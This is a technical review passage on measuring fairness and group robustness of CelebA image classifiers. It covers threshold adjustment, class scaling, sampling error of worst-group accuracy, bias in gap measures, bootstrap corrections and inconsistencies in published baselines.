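New thresholds almost eliminated the accuracy gap and raised the lower accuracy by 11 points, more than TARA did. The comparison favours the thresholds because Paul and colleagues chose them using validation images of older women, while the other methods were developed without any such images. The thresholds also require knowing the person's gender at test time.

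AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, did not change. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two old faces score 0.9 and 0.4 for "old", and two young faces score 0.6 and 0.2. The old face scores higher in three of the four old-young pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Moving a threshold does not change the scores, so it cannot change the AUC.

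The ordinary network's AUC was 0.772 for women and about 0.896 for men, so it was worse at ranking women by age, and changing the thresholds could not fix that. Its AUC for everyone together was 0.751, lower than either figure. This can happen when the same score means different things for the two genders, so that an old woman gets a lower score than a young man even though the network ranks people better within each gender than across both.

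The new thresholds also narrowed the gender gap partly by lowering men's accuracy, which fell from 80% to about 70%, while women's rose from 58% to 69%. Each gender had its own threshold, so the women's gain did not depend on the men's loss. If the men's threshold had not changed, overall accuracy would have been about 74.7%, higher than TARA's, with a gap of about 10.7 points. This would also have met the no-harm criterion for both women and men.

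AUC cannot replace accuracy, because people are affected by a classifier's answers, not by how it ranks images. A network with an excellent AUC can still misclassify most of a group if its threshold is badly placed. Using both measures helps show whether an improvement comes from a better network or a better threshold.

### Class-specific scaling

Separate thresholds for women and men require knowing each person's gender. Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, adjust the decision for each class instead, in the same way for everyone:

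1. Train a network as usual. For each image, it produces one score per class, such as 0.7 for "not blond" and 0.3 for "blond".
2. Multiply each score by a factor for its class, and choose the class with the highest product. With a factor of 3 for "blond" and 1 for "not blond", the products are 0.9 and 0.7, and the answer changes to "blond".
3. Try many factors on validation images with group labels, and keep those that give the best result on the chosen measure, such as worst-group accuracy.
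4. Apply these factors unchanged to the test images.

With two classes whose scores add up to one, multiplying one class's score by a factor is the same as moving a single threshold. Multiplying the "blond" score by 3, for example, makes the classifier predict "blond" whenever the original score exceeds 0.25. With more classes, Seo and Han search for one factor at a time. Neither version retrains the network.

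The table gives their worst-group accuracies on CelebA's blond-hair task, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| LfF | 55.6% | 78.7% |
| JTT | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% |

Scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 48 points and lowered its average accuracy by about three. JTT's lead of about 41 points over ERM disappeared once both used the best scaling factors, and Group DRO's lead shrank from 54 points to 7. Most of the apparent advantage of these methods on this task could therefore come from predicting "blond" more often rather than from recognizing blond hair better. Group DRO's remaining lead suggests that it improves the network somewhat, though it uses group labels for all training images.

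Seo and Han's more elaborate version sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's features and finds separate factors for each cluster. Each test image gets the factors of its cluster. This raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 87.2%, still without using gender labels for the training or test images.

Both versions need some group labels for validation. With 1% of the validation set, about 200 images, simple scaling still reached 79.2% on average, but the standard deviation over the runs was 10.3 points. The cluster version fell to 60.4%, because dividing the images into 20 clusters leaves only about ten in each.

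### Reporting the whole trade-off curve

Each choice of scaling factors gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracy. Plotting all the pairs produces a trade-off curve, and a published result is usually a single point on it. Two methods can differ widely in worst-group accuracy and still lie on the same curve. For example, Seo and Han found that the result of class reweighting, which gives rare classes more weight in training, lay on the curve that ERM reached by scaling alone.

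They summarise the curve in a number called robust coverage. For each level c between 0 and 1, they take the highest worst-group accuracy among all factors that keep average accuracy at c or above, and then average over the levels:

Robust coverage = ∫₀¹ max { WAₛ : AAₛ ≥ c } dc

Coverage summarizes the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy across thresholds. On CelebA, it was 83.0% for ERM, 77.3% for JTT, 74.1% for LfF and 87.3% for Group DRO. JTT and LfF therefore offer worse trade-offs overall than ERM, although they look far better at their usual thresholds.

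The curve is useful because it separates how good the network's scores are from where the developers set the threshold, while a single point mixes the two. A user who cares more about average accuracy can also see what each method would offer. Robust coverage loses part of this advantage because curves that cross can have the same area, and because it gives levels of average accuracy that no user would accept as much weight as the others. It also uses the factors that turn out best in hindsight, so a user who has to choose them on validation images may do worse.

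A curve based on class factors would probably be less informative for the smiling experiment, because the shortcut there harms groups in both classes. A shift towards "smiling" would help smiling men but lower accuracy on non-smiling women. Separate thresholds for each gender could help both groups, so a fair test of Echoes would compare it with an ERM network that uses such thresholds.

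## Sampling error with 125 test images per group

The balanced smiling test set of Hu and colleagues contains 1,000 photographs, 125 in each of its eight groups. The same networks would have had somewhat different accuracies and gaps on another 1,000 photographs chosen in the same way. This sampling error matters little for an average over thousands of images, but worst-group accuracy in this test depends on only 125, so two methods that differ by five points may be equally good.

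### The standard error of a group accuracy

Suppose a trained network would classify a share p of all possible images in a group correctly. Each test image is then like the toss of a biased coin, which counts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A single toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

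SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 125 test images per group, each image changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The 58.7% worst-group accuracy of Echoes has a standard error of √(0.587 × 0.413 / 125), or 4.4 points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives an interval of ±8.6 points, from 50.1% to 67.3%.

The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images in the group. Halving the interval therefore takes 500 images instead of 125, and narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 2,300.

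The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a network classifies all 125 images correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, although a network with a true accuracy of 97.6% would do so one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. CelebA has about twenty photographs per celebrity, so a group of 125 images may include several of the same person. Two photographs of one person provide less information about a network's accuracy than photographs of two people, so the formula then underestimates the standard error.

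### Intervals for the smiling results

The table applies the formula to the published worst-group accuracies, in per cent. The ± column is the variation that Hu and colleagues report over three training runs:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | ± over three runs | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 35.5 | 2.0 | 27.1 to 43.9 |
| ERM | 36.0 | 1.7 | 27.6 to 44.4 |
| BPA | 37.1 | 3.8 | 28.6 to 45.6 |
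| Group DRO | 37.9 | 1.6 | 29.4 to 46.4 |
| JTT | 38.7 | 2.4 | 30.2 to 47.2 |
| DebiAN | 41.1 | 4.3 | 32.5 to 49.7 |
| Echoes | 58.7 | 4.6 | 50.1 to 67.3 |

The worst-group accuracies of the six methods other than Echoes span 5.6 points, or seven images. When two networks are tested on separate images, the variances of their accuracies add, so the difference between LfF and DebiAN has a standard error of 6.1 points and an interval of about ±12 points. Six equally good networks, each tested on its own 125 images, would typically spread over about 11 points from lowest to highest. The ranking of these six methods by worst-group accuracy is therefore almost uninformative.

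Echoes' lead over ERM, by contrast, is 22.7 points with a standard error of 6.2, which gives an interval from about 11 to 35 points. Sampling error makes the size of the improvement uncertain but can hardly explain all of it.

The newer methods are harder to compare. Sebra's reported 65.3% is 6.6 points above Echoes. If Sebra's test set also had 125 images per group, as in the set-up it reused, the interval for that difference is also about ±12 points.

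Gaps are more precise because they use all 1,000 images. As long as neither difference in the gender-gap formula changes sign, the variance of the gap is the sum of the four cells' variances divided by four. With the cell accuracies reconstructed earlier for ERM, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the interval around ERM's gender gap of 41.0 is about ±4.6. The other baselines' gender gaps, which range from 37.6 to 42.1, all fall inside this interval.

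Echoes narrows the gender gap by 33.7 points. If its four cells are all near its average accuracy of 69.5%, the interval for this improvement is about ±7 points, so the improvement is clearly real. The same interval applies to the age gap, which Echoes narrows by only 4.3 points, from 11.1 to 6.8, so that improvement could be sampling error. The two age gaps vary by only 1.0 and 1.8 points over training runs, which makes the improvement look more certain than it is. Echoes also lowers average group accuracy by 6.5 points, which exceeds the interval of about ±3.7 points for that loss.

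### Why the lowest of eight accuracies is too low

The accuracy of a group chosen in advance is as likely to come out too high as too low. The lowest accuracy among several groups is not, because the minimum favours whichever group had bad luck with its images. If G groups have the same true accuracy p and the same number of test images, the expected minimum is approximately:

E[min] ≈ p − c × SE

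The constant c is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the lowest of G normally distributed numbers and their mean. Octadion and colleagues give 0.56 for two groups and 1.03 for four. For eight groups it is 1.42. If the true accuracy is 70% in all eight groups and each has 125 images, the standard error is 4.1 points and the expected worst-group accuracy is 70 − 1.42 × 4.1, or about 64%. The table would show a worst group about six points below the average even though the network is equally accurate on all eight.

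Dividing the same 1,000 images more finely makes the bias worse, because there are more chances of bad luck and fewer images in each group to even it out:

| Groups | Images per group | Standard error | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 4 | 250 | 2.9 | 67% |
| 8 | 125 | 4.1 | 64% |
| 16 | about 62 | 5.8 | 60% |
| 32 | about 31 | 8.2 | 53% |

The true accuracy is 70% in every row.

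The bias differs between methods. ERM's worst group, at 36.0%, is so far below the others that it would be the lowest in almost any test sample, so its minimum is nearly unbiased. Echoes brings the groups' accuracies closer together, so any of several groups could score lowest by chance, and the minimum tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy. Echoes' published lead of 22.7 points is therefore more likely to understate the true improvement than to overstate it.

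A coin flip has a true accuracy of 50% in every group, but its expected worst-group accuracy on this test set is only 43.6%. This changes the earlier comparison with Echoes on narrow eyes, because Echoes' score of 48.3% is below 50% but above the coin's expected score. On arched eyebrows, Echoes scored 35.5%, which is below both figures.

Octadion and colleagues encountered this bias with networks that returned a set of labels for each image. The set was supposed to contain the correct label 90% of the time in every group. With a separate threshold for each group, the average over groups was 90.2%, but the lowest group averaged only 87.3%. They then simulated a procedure that meets the target in every group, using their CelebA group sizes. The lowest group in the simulation averaged 88.5%, close to the 88.0% they had observed, so most of the apparent shortfall came from reporting the lowest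 of several noisy estimates.

### Worst-group accuracy with many groups

Mussard and colleagues studied how worst-group accuracy changes as the number of groups grows. Each dataset in their Stylized Meta-Album combines K kinds of subject, such as bird species, with K visual styles, such as Chinese painting. They increased K from 2 to 12, which raised the number of groups (K²) from 4 to 144. On their texture and aircraft images, worst-group accuracy dropped to zero or close to it, and most training methods became hard to tell apart. In several datasets this happened while accuracy over all groups remained fairly high.

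They offer two explanations. One is the statistical effect just described, and the other is that a larger collection of groups is more likely to include one that is really hard to classify. Their experiments do not separate the two. Their formula for the statistical effect puts the expected minimum √(2 ln K²) standard deviations below the mean. It approximates the trend well but overestimates the drop when there are few groups. For eight groups it gives √(2 ln 8) = 2.04 instead of 1.42, which would put the coin flip's expected worst-group accuracy at 40.9%.

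This is why they choose training settings by the average of the M worst groups, as mentioned earlier, although they still judge the final network by its single worst group. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent, when they chose the settings by three different criteria. The training method drew equally many images from each group, and there were 64 groups:

| Images | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
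|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Remote sensing | 56.9 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Averaging three groups gave the best result on five of the six datasets. Average accuracy also beat worst-group accuracy as a criterion on four of them, even though the goal was high worst-group accuracy. The evidence is weaker with 16 groups, where the new criterion won on only two datasets.

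The same average could also be reported for the smiling task. If all eight groups had a true accuracy of 70%, the mean of the three lowest measured accuracies would be about 66%, compared with 64% for the minimum. Using the mean would therefore reduce the bias by only a third, and it would also hide how low the worst group's accuracy is.

### Why a measured gap is too large

Absolute gaps have the opposite bias. If two alignment cells have the same true accuracy, the measured difference between them averages zero, but the absolute gap averages more than zero because negative differences are counted as positive.

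For a classifier that guesses by coin flip, with 250 images per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25 / 250), or 4.5 points. The mean absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean zero is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which is 3.6 points here. The gender gap and the age gap each average two such absolute differences, so both have an expected value of 3.6 points.

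The bias fades as the true difference grows, because the measured difference then rarely changes sign. With 70% accuracy and 250 images per cell, the expected values are:

| True difference between two cells | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

ERM's gender gap of 41.0 is thus practically unbiased, while gaps of a few points are partly noise. A debiasing method that reduced a true difference from two points to zero would barely change the published number. Averaging the gaps from several training runs doesn't help much, because each gap is already an absolute value. It would be better to average the signed differences and then take the absolute value.

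*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in every common summary of group differences it examined, including the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, their ratio, and the mean absolute deviation from the average. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all the summaries overestimated the true disparity, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. An attribute with forty categories, such as language, can therefore appear to cause more unfairness than one with fifteen, such as age bands, when the true disparities are equal. The paper warns that an exaggerated disparity may lead developers to give up accuracy to correct a problem that barely exists.

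Group size can also distort comparisons of calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard estimates of this error depend on the number of people tested, so comparing a large group with a small one can mislead. Equal groups avoid this distortion, which is one reason to use a balanced test set.

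### Variation between training runs

Training the same method twice gives two different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the training images are random. The ± reported over several runs is meant to measure this variation. It captures little of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images, since all the runs normally use the same ones.

An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose that of the 125 images in a group, a method's networks always classify 60 correctly and always misclassify 35. Each network has an even chance of classifying each of the remaining 30 correctly. Average accuracy is 60%, with a standard deviation between runs of √(30 × 0.25) / 125, or 2.2 points. The ± can show only this variation. A new set of 125 images would also contain different numbers of easy and hard images, which adds an error of 3.8 points that more training runs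 would not reduce.

The two parts combine to √(2.2² + 3.8²), or 4.4 points, the same as the standard-error formula gives for a single network with 60% accuracy. Averaging three runs lowers the total to 4.0 points. The intervals for the smiling results are a little too wide because they are calculated for a single network, while the results are means of three runs.

Hu and colleagues report ERM's average group accuracy as 76.0 ± 0.2, but the sampling error of that number is about 1.2 points, six times as large. They do not define the ±, but it is probably a standard deviation. If so, the training variation in Echoes' worst-group lead over ERM has a standard error of 2.8 points. Combining this in quadrature with the full sampling error of 6.2 points, which counts some of the noise twice, gives 6.8 points. The lead of 22.7 points is more than three times as large, although three runs give only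 a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs.

Fairness measures vary more between runs than overall performance does. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied this on census data and CelebA in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. For CelebA, they used smiling as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, and trained a small network for 300 epochs on features from a pretrained ResNet-50. Their fairness measure, average odds, is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

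Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their initial weights, and another 50 that differed only in the order of the training images. On CelebA, the fairness scores of networks trained with the same image order rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.92. For networks that shared only their initial weights, the correlation was 0.01. The order of the images thus accounts for most of the variation, and the images seen most recently have the strongest influence. On the census data, the researchers could shift accuracy from one group to another by reordering the training examples for a single epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy.

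Small groups are the most affected. In the census data, where the task was to predict high incomes, high-earning women were the rarest group. The share of them whose predictions changed during the later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. The smiling set-up of Hu and colleagues probably makes this problem worse, because its two rarest groups have only about ten training images each.

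Because fairness also fluctuates between the epochs of a single run, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring it at many epochs instead of training many networks. On the census data, the fairness scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. A protocol that reports only the last epoch could add these measurements with little extra compute. The method still needs to be tested on larger networks trained directly on images.

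Fixing the random seed does not always make the variation disappear. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* describes experiments in which researchers repeated the same training procedure with the same software seed and still found large differences in fairness.<br>

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that a team that can do only a few training runs cannot know whether the network it deploys is typical.

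Small test sets cause some of the variation between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test*, trained 60,000 networks for 64 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy varied by up to 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half came mostly from the particular images in it.

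This result does not apply to the smiling task, where the network is trained on skewed data and tested on a balanced set. Jordan notes that networks from different runs do differ in quality when the training and test data have different distributions. The task therefore requires both several training runs and an estimate of the sampling error.

### Paired tests on the same images

The intervals for differences between methods were calculated as if each method had its own test images. All methods actually classify the same images, and a paired test takes this into account. It uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help show which network is better.

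Suppose network A classifies 45 of the 125 images in a group correctly (36.0%) and network B 52 (41.6%). The following invented counts are both compatible with these scores:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar networks | 44 | 1 | 8 | 72 |
| Dissimilar networks | 30 | 15 | 22 | 58 |

If A and B were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The probability is about 4% for 8 to 1, which is some evidence that B is better, and about 32% for 22 to 15, which is no real evidence. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points for the similar networks and 4.8 for the dissimilar ones, compared with 6.2 for separate test sets.

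Readers cannot run this test on published accuracies, because it requires each network's prediction for every image, or at least the counts of disagreements. Some of the small differences between the smiling baselines might turn out to be real in a paired test, because several of these methods start from similar networks and may make similar mistakes.

The test compares two trained networks, so a claim about methods requires repeating it over several training runs. It also requires the same group for both networks, but their worst groups may differ. Comparing their worst-group accuracies requires the bootstrap instead.

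### Correcting a disparity for noise

Lum and colleagues show that one summary of group differences, the variance of the group accuracies, has a bias that is easy to calculate. The expected measured variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups. Subtracting an estimate of the second part gives a corrected estimate:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of p(1 − p) / n over the groups

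A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a network is tested on eight groups of 125 images each and classifies 94, 91, 89, 88, 86, 85, 83 and 79 of them correctly. Its accuracies range from 75.2% to 63.2%, with a mean of 69.5%. The measured variance of the eight accuracies is 14.2 squared points. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 16.9, gives a corrected variance of −2.7, which is set to zero. Eight equally accurate groups would typically show a spread of this size, so the 12-point gap between the highest and lowest accuracies is not good evidence that the network is worse for one group than for another.

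A corrected variance of zero means that the test cannot distinguish the groups' differences from noise, so the groups may still be unequal. The correction barely changes the variance for ERM because its cell accuracies vary far more than sampling error could explain. The variance also does not show which group is worst off, so it can only supplement the group accuracies.

### Bootstrap within groups

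The bootstrap estimates sampling error by treating the test images as a stand-in for the whole population. For worst-group accuracy on the smiling test set, the steps are:

1. From the 125 images in each group, draw 125 at random with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the eight group accuracies and note the lowest.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
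4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing images within each group keeps the groups equal in size. For a paired comparison of two methods, a researcher draws the same images for both and records the difference each time. If the test set contains several photographs of the same people, sampling by person is safer than sampling by image.

Octadion and colleagues bootstrap over training runs and then over data splits within each run, so their intervals include both sources of error. In their ResNet-50 experiments on CelebA with separate thresholds for each group, the lowest group's result had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across training seeds and 1.9 points across data splits. Error bars computed over seeds alone would have left out nearly all of the uncertainty. The difference is unusually large because they retrained only the last layer of each network.

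Bootstrapping a biased measure does not remove the bias and can even double it. A classifier that guesses by coin flip has a true worst-group accuracy of 50%, but its measured worst-group accuracy averages 43.6%. Each bootstrap sample adds a second round of noise to the measured accuracies, so the lowest group accuracy in a bootstrap sample averages about 41%. An interval around 41% can easily miss the true value of 50%.

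Lum and colleagues solve this for the variance with a second correction. The sampling variance of a group's accuracy in a bootstrap sample is 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n², almost twice the usual amount, and they subtract this larger quantity. They tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often, in per cent, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did contain it:

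| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

This case, with a hundred groups of about fifty people, is much harder than one with eight groups of 125. The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. For a classifier that predicted income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals with two corrections included zero.

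No equally simple correction exists for the minimum. One alternative is to identify the worst group on half of the images and measure its accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased accuracy for the chosen group because the second half played no part in the choice. However, the measurement uses about 62 images instead of 125, and it overestimates worst-group accuracy if the chosen group is not really the worst.

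### Testing on all available images

A larger test set reduces all of these errors. CelebA's official test set has 19,962 images, about twenty times as many as the balanced smiling set. Seo and colleagues reported group-balanced accuracy on this test set. This measure counts all groups equally, even though the groups differ in size, by giving each image a weight of 1/(G × n_g), where G is the number of groups and n_g is the size of the image's group.

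The blond-hair task shows what this gains. Its smallest test group is the 180 blond men, so a balanced test set could have at most 4 × 180 = 720 images and would discard 96% of the data. The table gives standard errors in points for a network that is 90% accurate in every group:

| Measure | 180 images per group | All 19,962 images |
|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced accuracy | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Difference between blond women and blond men | 3.2 | 2.3 |
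| Accuracy on blond men | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Using all the images almost halves the sampling error of group-balanced accuracy, but it doesn't change the error for blond men, because all of their images were already included. If they are the worst group, worst-group accuracy is no more precise than before. Precision could improve more on the smiling task if its smallest group has well over 125 images. With 500, the interval for an accuracy of 58.7% would shrink from ±8.6 to ±4.3 points.

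Reweighting or resampling test images adds no new information. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) warn that using either method on real data to imitate a different population gives noisy results when a few images carry much of the weight. Octadion and colleagues, for example, made blond men 47.5% of their CelebA test sets by drawing 7,095 images with replacement from only about 140 different ones. At 85% accuracy, the correct standard error for 140 images is 3.0 points, but a calculation based on 7,095 would give 0.4.

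Van Breugel and colleagues propose generating additional test data instead. They train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce many artificial examples of the small group, and repeat this with several models to estimate uncertainty. In their experiments, this method gave better estimates of accuracy on small groups than the real test data alone. They worked mainly with tabular data such as census records. For faces, a generative model would also have to produce realistic smiles for a group it had seen few examples of, and any mistake would distort the test.

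Balancing by discarding images is still reasonable sometimes. When testing each image takes a lot of work, for instance because people must check the labels by hand, spreading a fixed number of images evenly over the groups is the best way to find the weakest one. Equal groups also keep a small group from coming last merely because its accuracy is noisier. A researcher comparing a new method with published results may also need the original balanced set. If the images are already labelled and testing takes little work, a good compromise is to report results on both the balanced set, for comparison, and the full set, for precision.

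## Tuning, checkpoint choice and borrowed baselines

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same method because they tune it differently, stop training at a different point or copy scores from earlier work. On the smiling task, Group DRO looks almost useless in one paper but has the smallest average gap in another.

### Group DRO in two experiments

Hu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% for Group DRO, barely above ERM's 36.0%. Kappiyath and colleagues later obtained their data with the code from that experiment and used the same type of network, a ResNet-18. They reported an average gap of −5.79 points for Group DRO, compared with −22.83 for ERM and −9.82 for their own method, Sebra.

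The two papers define gaps differently, but the appendix to the Sebra paper lists Group DRO's separate gaps: −5.67 for gender, −2.60 for age and −9.11 for both, with an in-distribution accuracy of 90.08%. If the two skews are independent, this means 90.5% accuracy on AA, 87.5% on AC, 84.4% on CA and 81.0% on CC. The table converts the 2025 results to the formulas of 2023:

| Measure | ERM, 2023 | Group DRO, 2023 | ERM, 2025 | Group DRO, 2025 |
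|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group accuracy | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 85.9 |
| Gender gap | 41.0 | 40.6 | 32.9 | 6.3 |
| Age gap | 11.1 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 3.3 |

ERM's results changed moderately between the two experiments, and Group DRO's changed much more. Group DRO's 2025 results are better than those of Echoes in 2023 on all three measures.

The most likely reason is tuning. Hu and colleagues reported every method's last epoch and used no bias-labelled validation images, while Kappiyath and colleagues gave all methods a small validation set with gender and age labels to choose settings. Group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping to differ from ERM, and a labelled validation set helps researchers find settings that provide enough of it. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed, since neither group compared the two selection rules on otherwise identical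 networks.

The 2023 rule makes sense for methods meant to work without bias labels. It is hard to justify for Group DRO, which already uses the gender and age labels of all 8,000 training images. Anyone able to run Group DRO could set aside a few hundred of those images for validation. The 2023 result therefore measures how Group DRO performs without tuning, not what a user with the labels could achieve.

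### Scores from different networks in one row

In the main results table of Kappiyath and colleagues, Group DRO's average gap of −5.79 stands next to a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%. These two numbers cannot describe the same networks:

1. The three gaps add up to 3 × −5.79, or −17.4 points. If none of them is positive, no cell can be more than 17.4 points below the in-distribution accuracy of 90.1%, so every cell has at least 72.7%.
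2. Each cell of the balanced test set pools two groups of equal size, and its accuracy is their mean. Even if one group had 100%, the other would have at least 2 × 72.7 − 100, or about 45%.
3. The separate gaps narrow this further. The lowest cell has 81.0%, so no group can be below 62%.

A group with 37.9% accuracy would lower its cell to 69% or less, twelve points below the lowest cell. The combined gap has a standard deviation of 3.3 points over four runs, so variation between runs can't explain the difference.

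The 37.9% does match the 2023 result of Hu and colleagues. The worst-group accuracies of ERM, LfF, JTT and DebiAN are also identical in both papers, as are the ± values of all five methods. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce ten numbers exactly, so these scores almost certainly come from the earlier paper.

Kappiyath and colleagues cite the paper by Li and colleagues that introduced UrbanCars as the source of their baselines on that dataset, but they give no source for the worst-group column on CelebA. Reusing published baselines is common and saves computation, but one row here combines networks trained and selected under different rules, which makes it harder to interpret.

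For the other four baselines, the borrowed scores are compatible with the new gaps, so arithmetic alone would not have revealed that the two were mixed. UrbanCars has a mismatch in the opposite direction. ERM's in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and combined gap of −69.2 imply an accuracy of 28.4% when both background and object are unusual. That figure is the mean of two groups, so the worst-group accuracy can't be higher, but the table gives it as 33.2%. JTT's worst-group score on UrbanCars, 33.3 ± 6.9, again matches the 2023 score, while Group DRO's is 75.7% instead of 20.8%.

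The CelebA table therefore doesn't establish that Sebra has a higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO. The table puts Sebra about 27 points ahead, at 65.3%, but the Group DRO networks with the small gaps must have a worst-group accuracy between 62% and 81%, so they may well be ahead of Sebra. Sebra still beats ERM by at least 12.6 points, though perhaps not by the 29.3 in the table, because ERM's worst-group accuracy in the 2025 experiment can't be above the 52.7% in its lowest cell.

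### What labelled validation images are worth

A validation set drawn from the same skewed source as the training images needs no bias labels, but choosing a network by its accuracy on that set favors networks that rely on gender and age. About 90% of the set's images belong to AA, where this reliance does no harm. Kappiyath and colleagues report in-distribution accuracies of 96.4% for ERM, 90.1% for Group DRO and 88.6% for Sebra. A researcher choosing by this measure would pick ERM, which has the largest average gap of the three.

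Labels alone don't solve the problem if the validation set is as skewed as the training set, because it then contains almost no CC images. A balanced validation set of 1,000 images would contain about twelve times as many CC images as the training set. Researchers who tune on a balanced set therefore have far more information about these images than the training data provide, even if their method is called unsupervised.

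Every method in a comparison, including ERM, should have the same access to that information. With labelled validation images, a researcher can adjust ERM's decision thresholds or retrain its last layer, as DFR does. A baseline can still perform badly with this access. In the CelebA results for Sebra, DFR's in-distribution accuracy is 60.1%, and its gaps imply an average group accuracy of about 46%, which is no better than chance. DFR classifies blond hair well in other papers, so this score probably reflects a problem with its training or tuning rather than a weakness of the method.

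### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training, usually after an epoch. According to *BiasEdit*, several earlier papers chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting test images and then reported that accuracy. This inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, just as the lowest of several group accuracies tends to be too low. Choosing a checkpoint this way also relies on information that no user would have before deployment.

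The paper measures the effect by evaluating the same methods under both rules. One rule picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on validation images that have the training skew, and the other picks it by accuracy on conflicting test images. The next table shows results for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually reveals the digit, with 1% conflicting images in training. DFA swaps features between images to break the correlation, and SelecMix blends pairs of images. The numbers are test accuracies in per cent:

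| Method | Conflicting, chosen on validation | Aligned, chosen on validation | Conflicting, chosen on test | Aligned, chosen on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8 | 99.8 | 40.6 | 99.8 |
| DFA | 25.2 | 97.1 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| LfF | 50.4 | 94.7 | 71.0 | 82.3 |
| SelecMix | 73.5 | 97.2 | 78.9 | 93.2 |
| BiasEdit | 92.7 | 96.4 | 93.5 | 96.4 |

The choice of checkpoint moves DFA from last to fourth of nine methods on conflicting images but hardly affects ERM. A paper that applied the test-set rule to all methods would therefore report DFA 32 points ahead of ERM, while under the validation rule DFA is 13 points behind. Neither rule shows how DFA would perform with a labelled validation set, though the result would probably fall between the two.

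Choosing on the test set can also select a network that has overcorrected. Under the validation rule, SelecMix trained on Waterbirds with no conflicting images had 54.7% accuracy on conflicting test images and 84.2% on aligned ones, which show birds on their usual background. Under the test-set rule, the figures were 83.7% and 27.9%. The second network ranks first among all nine methods on conflicting images alone, but last on the mean of the two accuracies.

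### An ERM baseline eleven points higher

*BiasEdit* follows the Sebra paper's evaluation protocol in a CelebA experiment but reports a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% for ERM, compared with 36.0% in the Sebra paper. The BiasEdit method reaches 63.4%.

The paper does not state whether "group" means one of the eight groups or one of the four alignment cells. If it means the cells, ERM's accuracy of about 46.2% on CC in 2023 is enough to explain the higher baseline. If it means the eight groups, this ERM network is much better than the earlier one. The definition also affects the comparison with Sebra, whose lowest accuracy is 68.3% across the cells and 65.3% across the groups.

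The test set seems to differ as well. Accuracies averaged over three runs on 125 or 250 images can take only certain values, and the published scores are not among them. Eight of the nine scores would fit three runs with 400 images in the worst group, but other combinations are possible.

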